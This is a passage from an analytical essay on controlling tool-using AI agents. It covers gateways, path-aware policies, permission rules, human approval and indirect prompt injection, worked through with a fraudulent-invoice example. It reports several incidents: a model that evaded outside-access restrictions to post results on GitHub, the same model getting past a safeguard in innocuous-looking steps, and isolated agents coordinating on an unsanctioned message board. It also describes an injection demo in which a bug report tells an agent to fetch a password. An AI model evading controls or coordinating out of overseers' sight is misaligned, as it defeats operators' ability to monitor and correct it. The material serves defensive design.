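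The result extends to rules about sequences of actions, such as "no more than three emails" or "no email after opening the payroll file". An exact monitor exists if an algorithm can decide whether the actions so far and the next one break the rule, and if later actions cannot undo the violation. A monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce "the program must eventually send a receipt", because at any given moment the program might still send one later.

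The advantage disappears if the violation lies in what the program delivers. Suppose the rule forbids giving a customer any program that would ever send an email. The monitor can detect the delivery, but to decide whether to stop it, it has to determine from the delivered program's text whether that program would ever send an email, which is the same undecidable problem as before. If the monitor also controls the computer where the customer runs the program, it can allow the delivery and block the email there.

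The proof also depends on complete mediation. Somebody has to specify the banned actions precisely, and the monitor has to observe every action and be able to stop it before it takes effect.

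## 2023 to 2026: tool-using systems and the assumptions they break

In a prompt-response system, the model takes no actions, so the exact monitor that Amer and colleagues describe has nothing to check. In an agent, the model's text includes tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to run code, read a file or send a message. The software carries out each request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model writes a final answer.

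Suppose a furniture company gives an agent access to its mailbox, supplier records and bank account. Each morning a clerk types, "Pay the invoices that are due." One day a fraudster emails the company a €4,200 invoice for oak that appears to come from Halden Timber, a supplier the company has used for years. A line at the bottom gives new bank details and asks customers to update their records. The agent updates the record, sends the money to the fraudster's account and replies, "Paid today, thank you."

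None of these messages contains abuse, dangerous advice or anything else that a typical content policy forbids, so a text filter would pass them all. A personal data filter might mask the account number, but the agent needs account numbers to make payments, so the company would have had to switch that rule off. Static filters work only if the system around them meets certain conditions. Chatbots met six of these well enough that developers could mostly take them for granted, but the invoice payment breaks all six.

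### All traffic crosses the gateway

A chatbot receives questions and returns answers over a single route, so a gateway on that route can inspect every message unless someone calls the model directly.

The furniture company's agent connects to the model, the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank. A gateway in front of the model receives the request to pay, because the model writes it, and later receives the bank's confirmation, because the software includes it in the next prompt. The payment itself goes straight from the agent's software to the bank. If the agent can write and run code, the gateway may receive even less, because a single script can make fifty payments and the gateway receives the script but none of the payments.

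Vendors have responded by putting a second gateway between the agent and its tools. In December 2025, Amazon released a preview of a control called Policy, which intercepts every tool call in real time, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March 2026. The customer's rules are separate from the agent's code, so a security team can change them without modifying the agent.

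Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points at which software can check an agent. At each point, a rule can allow the action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it, for example to a person. In a post about connecting its product to Microsoft's toolkit, agentgateway (2026) lists which of the eight a gateway can handle. The table applies these points to the invoice.

| Point | What the check reads | In the invoice example | Can the gateway check it? |
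|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts | Identity and settings | The agent's login | No |
| User input | The user's request | "Pay the invoices that are due" | No |
| Before a model call | Messages, context and tool definitions | The email, inside the prompt | Yes |
| After a model call | The model's reply | The request to pay | Yes |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name and parameters | Payee, account and amount | Yes |
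| After a tool call | The tool's result | The email, fresh from the mailbox | Yes |
| Final output | The answer to the user | "One invoice paid" | No |
| Agent stops | Records of the session | The log of the payment | No |

The gateway covers the most important point in this case, the moment before the payment. Developers have to cover the other four somewhere else, such as in the software that runs the agent.

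A tool gateway, like a model gateway, depends on the assumption that all traffic passes through it. Amazon's rules apply only to tool calls that go through its gateway, so calls that an agent makes by another route are not checked. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business platform whose tool gateway is the only path from its agents to the outside world, and calls bypassing it "architecturally impossible". That is true only while nobody gives an agent another credential or network connection. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) instead treats it as an assumption that an agent stays inside the environment where software can intercept its actions, and lists agents that change their own code as an open problem. If a company rents an agent from a supplier that provides only logs, the company can detect a bad action afterwards but cannot prevent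 it.

Two accounts from the summer of 2026 describe agents that got out of the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model got around the restrictions meant to block outside access and posted its results there publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met these restrictions. Any check on the approved routes would have missed the post, because the model found a route that its operators did not know about.

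The other case was a security evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked from records that OpenAI supplied and took no payment. It says a small fraction of the agents' communication is missing from its data. OpenAI's plan included no channel between the agents that a filter could have been set up to read.

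### Each exchange can be judged alone

Most questions to a chatbot make sense by themselves. In the 2020 experiment by Xu and colleagues, giving a classifier the earlier turns of a conversation improved its judgements only slightly.

An agent's steps depend heavily on each other. Updating a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are both routine. But it is suspicious if an agent changes the details following instructions in an email, then pays the new account two minutes later. A filter that checks the update and the payment separately cannot connect them.

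Kaptein and colleagues put this into a formula. They call the list of steps that an agent has taken its path, and they record the type, input and output of each step. A policy is then a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) ∈ [0, 1],

where A is the agent's identity, P is the path so far, s* is the action the agent proposes to take next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The value is the probability that taking the action would break the policy. The furniture company could use this one:

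π = 1, if s* is a payment to a supplier, P contains a change to that supplier's bank details, and no later step in P records a person's approval of the change;

π = 0, otherwise.

This policy stops the payment to the stranger. Ordinary access control cannot express it, because a permission such as "this agent may make payments" uses only A and the type of action. A content filter does not help either, because it reads only the text of a single step. As Kaptein and colleagues point out, such a filter can find a social security number in an email but cannot tell whether the agent read confidential deal data before sending the email.

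Memory makes the problem harder. If the agent updates the record on Monday and pays on Thursday as part of a new task, Thursday's path contains a payment but no change of bank details. The company might also use one agent to maintain supplier records and another to make payments, in which case neither path contains both steps. The shared record Σ is meant for these cases. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that must keep its advisers and traders apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Together they cross the barrier between the two groups, although each acts within its own permissions.

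The check can keep a few running values, such as "Halden Timber: bank details changed, not yet approved", and update them after each step, so it need not reread the whole path. Kaptein and colleagues argue that this takes little time compared with the model calls, which seems right for rules as simple as theirs.

Their method for scoring several policies at once is less convincing. They calculate the probability that an action breaks at least one policy using the earlier formula for independent checks, although policies about related risks may not be independent. This would rarely matter in practice, since most of their policies return either 0 or 1. Rating a whole task by its score at the final step is a more serious weakness. If the furniture company only logged violations and let the agent continue, the payment would score 1, but the thank-you email after it would score 0, and so would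 the task. Using the highest score from any step would be safer.

The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, but OpenAI offers some practical evidence for judging whole paths. In another incident with the same long-running model, a safeguard blocked an attempt, and the model then got around the safeguard in steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the entire session and can stop it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity.

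OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results itself, and it gives no numbers. The replay also doesn't measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI acknowledges that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since.

Even a monitor of this kind follows only one session. In the case of the message board that METR investigated, someone reading a single agent's session might have noticed it sending messages it should not have been able to send, but only a comparison across sessions would have revealed that there were about 1,200 participants.

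### Instructions come from the user and data does not instruct

Nearly all the text in a chatbot's input comes from the user and the developer. Some chatbots also retrieve documents, but the operator often controls those. GOV.UK Chat, for example, searches pages that the government publishes.

An agent reads text from anyone who can send an email or put up a web page. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but the model still processes them all the same way. If the retrieved text contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection and have described such attacks since early 2023.

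Programs that used databases once had a similar weakness. They mixed commands with text that visitors had typed, so attackers could type commands of their own. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the same solution may never fully work for language models, because they don't distinguish data from instructions. It advised organisations to focus on reducing the risk and the damage.

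The line about new bank details on the invoice is an instruction of this kind, and it is particularly hard for a filter to catch. It doesn't mention AI or tell the agent to disregard its rules, and real suppliers announce a change of bank in much the same words. A filter that allowed the genuine announcements would probably allow this one too.

The assumption can fail without anyone being hostile. The contest instructions that OpenAI's model followed were ordinary directions for entrants, and whoever wrote them presumably did not know that the model's user had told it something different. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them on this problem kept them following instructions for longer.

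One response is to check what tools return before the model reads it. Microsoft's Azure guardrails can now check the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are for agents only, and Microsoft still labels them as previews. All four checks use trained classifiers, so the tool checks apply the older kind of filter at new points.

Matsuzaki, in *Securing AI agents*, demonstrates checks at the same four stages with a product from the monitoring software company Datadog. In the demonstration, a user asks an agent to summarise a bug report that contains an instruction to fetch a password (a dummy) and include it in the reply. Matsuzaki turns blocking off to follow the attack to the end, and records the verdict and the added delay at each check.

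| What the check read | Verdict | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Safe | 1.83 seconds |
| The call to fetch the bug report | Safe | 1.88 seconds |
| The bug report | Unsafe | 1.46 seconds |
| The call to fetch the password | Unsafe | 2.16 seconds |
| The password | Unsafe | 1.56 seconds |
| The final answer | Unsafe | 1.55 seconds |

A chatbot filter would have correctly passed the user's request, which was harmless. The bug report contained the malicious instruction. With blocking on, the software would have replaced the report with a notice, so the model would never have read the instruction.

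The six checks added 10.4 seconds to a request for one summary. At this speed, checking each email once would add a minute or more for an agent that reads forty emails in a morning. The demonstration consisted of a single staged attack with a blunt instruction. Matsuzaki reports no tests on harmless tasks, so the demonstration does not show how often the product would stop an agent from doing legitimate work.

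Matsuzaki also compared this setup with an agent that Amazon runs on the customer's behalf, where the customer's check on a tool receives the parameters of the current call but none of the conversation. That check can recognise a password in the result, but a check needs the conversation to detect that an agent summarising a bug report has no reason to retrieve one. Even the full conversation would not help much with the invoice, because the clerk asked the agent to pay the invoices and the agent is paying one.

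### The harm lies in the text

A slur or a leaked phone number does harm through the text itself, so blocking the text prevents the harm. Even dangerous instructions from a chatbot do no damage until somebody reads them. In these cases, a filter that checks the text is therefore checking roughly the right thing.

The agent's request to the bank might read

pay(supplier = "Halden Timber", account = "…7714", amount = 4200).

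The same line would be correct if account 7714 belonged to Halden Timber. No classifier can detect the difference from the text, because it depends on who owns the account. The reverse mistake is also possible. A programming agent's request to "kill" a frozen program might set off a violence filter, although the command only closes the program.

A model's own training leaves a related gap. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) cites research in which safe behaviour in text did not reliably carry over to tool calls. Operators who test how a model answers harmful questions therefore also need to test how it uses its tools.

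Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes to authorise each action separately. He argues that filters limit what a model generates, and that once the text has passed, the action goes ahead by default. In his system the default is refusal. The software first converts the agent's request into a standard form, with fields such as the actor, the operation, the resource and the parameters. "Deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool calls with the same meaning all become the same record. A fixed function then compares this record, Â, with the policies, P, and the state of the system, S:

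the action runs if and only if B(Â, P, S) = PERMIT.

The other two possible results are DENY and DEFER, which holds the action until someone approves it. If the check fails or times out, the action does not run. The program that carries out actions accepts an action only if it arrives with a signed permit for that exact record.

In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, half the decisions took less than about 2.2 milliseconds and 95% took less than 9.6, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes. He also sent the same request a million times, and the system never carried it out twice. That would be useful to an accounts department, where paying an invoice twice is a common mistake. But the standard form of a request would have to include the invoice number. Otherwise, the system would treat two genuine orders for the same amount of oak as one request and pay the supplier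 only once.

Some of Fatmi's claims need caution. He works for Faramesh Labs, which makes the system. He calls the boundary non-bypassable but reports that 99.93% of attempts were covered in normal operation. By his own definition, this means that about seven in 10,000 actions ran without a valid permit. He attributes these to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, but the guarantee is supposed to hold under those conditions. His statement that guardrails let actions through when they fail is also too general, since several of the gateways described earlier block a request when a check breaks.

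More importantly, Fatmi leaves the correctness of the agent's intentions out of scope. If the company's policy permits supplier payments of up to €5,000, his system will authorise the €4,200, record the decision immutably and send the money to the stranger.

Amazon's Policy follows the same approach. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a gateway with a policy attached blocks every call by default, and the customer writes rules in the Cedar language to permit particular calls. In one example, a rule permits refunds below $500, and another forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. The same request always gets the same answer, and if one rule permits a call that another forbids, the call is blocked, whatever order the rules are in.

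The rule's decision is only as reliable as the facts in the request. AWS distinguishes facts that come from the user's login, which the model cannot change, from facts that the model supplies in the tool call. A customer's platinum status comes from the login, but in the refund example the model supplies both the amount and the order date. If it misreads the date and enters "2 September" for an order from 2 March, the rule checks the wrong date and allows the refund. A limit on the amount is safer, because the tool pays out the same amount that the rule checked. For dates and account numbers, the tool should look up the true value in a record that the agent cannot edit.

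### A person reads the answer before anything happens

A chatbot given the same invoice might have told the clerk, "Halden Timber has new bank details. Here is the updated payment form." The clerk could then have phoned the supplier before paying. This extra check caught many of the mistakes that chatbot filters missed, and the filters' designers did not have to build it.

When the agent pays the invoice itself, the clerk finds out afterwards. Withdrawing an answer from a screen is at least possible, if imperfect, but a bank may be unable to recover money that has left the account. OpenAI had a similar problem with the contest entry that its model posted on GitHub. The company closed the submission quickly, but several other entrants had already read it and used its method, and later record-setting entries cite it.

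The obvious response is to bring back human review. OpenAI advises developers who build agents to pause for human approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands, and to use automatic guardrails for inputs, outputs and tool-call arguments. In Pan and Hou's platform, a tool call rated medium or high risk stays on hold until someone confirms it, even if the system restarts.

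Human approval is hard to sustain when agents propose many actions. Suppose the agents in a company propose 200 payments and record changes a day, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, so the agents would do the data entry but someone would still spend most of a working day reviewing it. AWS warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Kaptein and colleagues make the same point about reviewers who face too much context in too little time. They add that an earlier step may already have broken a rule by the time a request reaches the reviewer.

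So most systems ask for approval selectively. Pan and Hou give every task a risk score,

R = 0.35a + 0.25b + 0.25c + 0.15d,

where a is the severity of the operation (0 for reading, 0.3 for a single change, 0.7 for a batch of changes and 1 for destroying data), b measures how many business objects it affects, c is 1 if it crosses an organisational boundary and 0 otherwise, and d is the recent failure rate of similar tasks. They set the weights with the help of experts who had labelled 120 tasks. About 55% of the platform's tasks are simple enough to skip review altogether, and about 15% get the full treatment. They report a success rate of 88.9%, with 0.5% of tasks producing what they call unreviewed risk execution errors, and a 46.8% reduction in delay compared with giving every task the full treatment. These figures come from the designers' own platform, so another company's results could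 be quite different.

The Halden Timber payment would score very low. It is a single change (a = 0.3) to very few objects, within one organisation, and the agent has presumably paid many invoices without trouble. R is then a little over 0.105, well below the lowest threshold of 0.25. Because the payment changes something, a second LLM call would still review it, but a person probably would not. Such a score measures how much damage an action could do rather than how likely it is to be a mistake, and €4,200 is a small amount for a furniture company.

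The information a reviewer sees matters as much as having a reviewer. A clerk asked "Pay Halden Timber €4,200 for oak?" will say yes, since the company does buy oak from Halden Timber. If the clerk also sees that the account number was changed two minutes ago because of an email, they have a reason to phone and check. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat approval as a step that a policy should call for, with the relevant part of the path attached.

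### The rules' authors can list the bad cases in advance

The same kinds of harm recur in chatbots, and policy writers can name most of them, although nobody has listed every harmful text. China's technical committee settled on 31 risks, and a company can add its own banned topics.

When a model has tools, the harmful cases are combinations of tool calls. An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps can call them in 20¹⁰ sequences, or about ten trillion, not counting the different inputs it can give each tool. The agent's developers do not know which combinations are harmful either. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests missed the behaviour that led the company to pause its long-running model, and it concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything.

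Amazon's Policy and Fatmi's system use permission rules, which list what is allowed and refuse everything else. An action that nobody thought to list is therefore stopped, whereas a blocklist would let it through. Amazon's gateway also leaves tools that the rules would always deny off the list that the agent receives, so the model is unlikely to request them.

This works well against unexpected actions, such as an agent trying to delete the supplier records. It helps less when the harm comes from a type of action the company has to allow. Koch's rules for an imaginary purchasing agent include that only approved vendors may receive orders and that a person must approve purchases above €5,000. Both rules are precise, and software can check them before anything happens. The table applies these two rules, and two more that a cautious company might add, to the Halden Timber payment.

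| Rule | Result for the wrong payment |
|---|---|
| Pay only approved suppliers | Allowed, because Halden Timber is approved |
| Ask a person about payments above €5,000 | Allowed, because the amount is €4,200 |
| Pay only the account on the supplier's record | Allowed, because the agent has already changed the record |
| After a change of bank details, pay nothing until a person confirms the change | Stopped |

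Only the last rule works, and somebody had to think of it. That was easy here because accountants have long known about false changes of bank details, but there is no such experience to draw on for a kind of mistake that nobody has made yet. The third rule would also have worked if the company had not given the agent permission to edit bank details. Koch recommends this kind of restriction and notes that an approved-vendor rule is far easier to enforce on an agent that has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

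*AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), a post on the blog of the gateway vendor Zuplo, recommends more general controls that have the same problem: identity checks, credentials that work on only one server, a limited choice of tools, and limits on where data can go. All four would contain an agent that an attacker had taken over completely. But the Halden Timber payment passes them all, because the right agent uses the right credential and the right tool to send a payment order to the company's own bank.

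Authors also make mistakes in the rules they do write. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund the first was meant to allow. In another example, adding a condition to an exception makes a previously blocked order for 73 limited-edition items eligible for a discount, although the change looks like a tightening. Amazon's software finds such errors automatically by converting the rules into logical formulas. This is possible because Cedar has no loops, so the general limits on analyzing arbitrary programs do not apply to it. The analysis can prove that two rules conflict, but it cannot detect that the company forgot to write a rule about bank details.

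Some requirements do not fit into a rule of this kind. Koch's imaginary company also wants its agent to rank suppliers fairly, and he leaves that to periodic audits and human review because "fair" is too open-ended for a check before each action. Refusing everything else by default also has a drawback if the oak runs out and only a new supplier has any, because the agent cannot order it until someone updates the list.

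### Text filters as one layer

Companies have kept their text filters while adding these controls. Slack applies content filters to its AI features, including its workplace agent, Slackbot. In November 2026 administrators could choose among three settings.

| Setting | What the filters are meant to block |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Everything in Default, plus profiling of particular employees, for example by performance |
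| Default | Prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity |
| None | Nothing further |

Even with the filters set to "None", Slack's other protections stay on, including phishing checks on links, checks on the format of answers, and the safety training of the underlying models. Slack says administrators might relax the filters because they can block legitimate work, such as questions about company policy or searches for security information. Slack probably wouldn't offer that choice if the filters were the only protection.

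Slack's filters still address harms that permission rules cannot. If an employee asks Slackbot who the least productive person on the team is, the answer itself can do the harm without any tool call. An agent that talks to people therefore needs the older content checks on its replies as well as new checks on its actions.

People disagree more about whether text filters are worth using against prompt injection, because the filters will always miss some attacks. nate concedes that such filters catch attacks and "earn their spot", but objects to vendors who present them as a guarantee. Even a filter that catches 95% of attempts is weak against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

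Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of success may rise more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if they were. nate quotes Anthropic figures showing that an attack on one of its models succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Independent attempts at 0.1% would have reached about 9.5%. A model that resists an attack once tends to resist similar ones, but 5% is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account. Anthropic concludes that protection in the model is not enough on its own.

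Defenders of partial filters reply that many attackers do not adapt. Someone who sends the same false invoice to ten thousand companies is unlikely to study how each one responds. A lightweight filter removes some of those emails before they reach the model, which leaves fewer for the permission rules to handle.

Suppose the furniture company receives 20 false invoices a year and its payment rules stop 90% of them. It pays the other two, at €4,200 each, and loses €8,400. A filter that catches half of the false invoices, independently of the payment rules, would halve that loss. If the filter also wrongly flags 0.5% of 20,000 genuine emails, somebody has to check 100 of them. At two minutes each, this takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a year, which is worth doing to save €4,200.

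These figures are invented. The filter is useful only if it catches some invoices that the payment rules would miss and its false alarms cause little disruption. A filter that recognises only clumsy forgeries adds little if the payment rules already stop those. Some of the detectors that Liu tested interrupted more than half of an agent's harmless tasks, and a company that had to restart half of its payment runs would soon switch the filter off.
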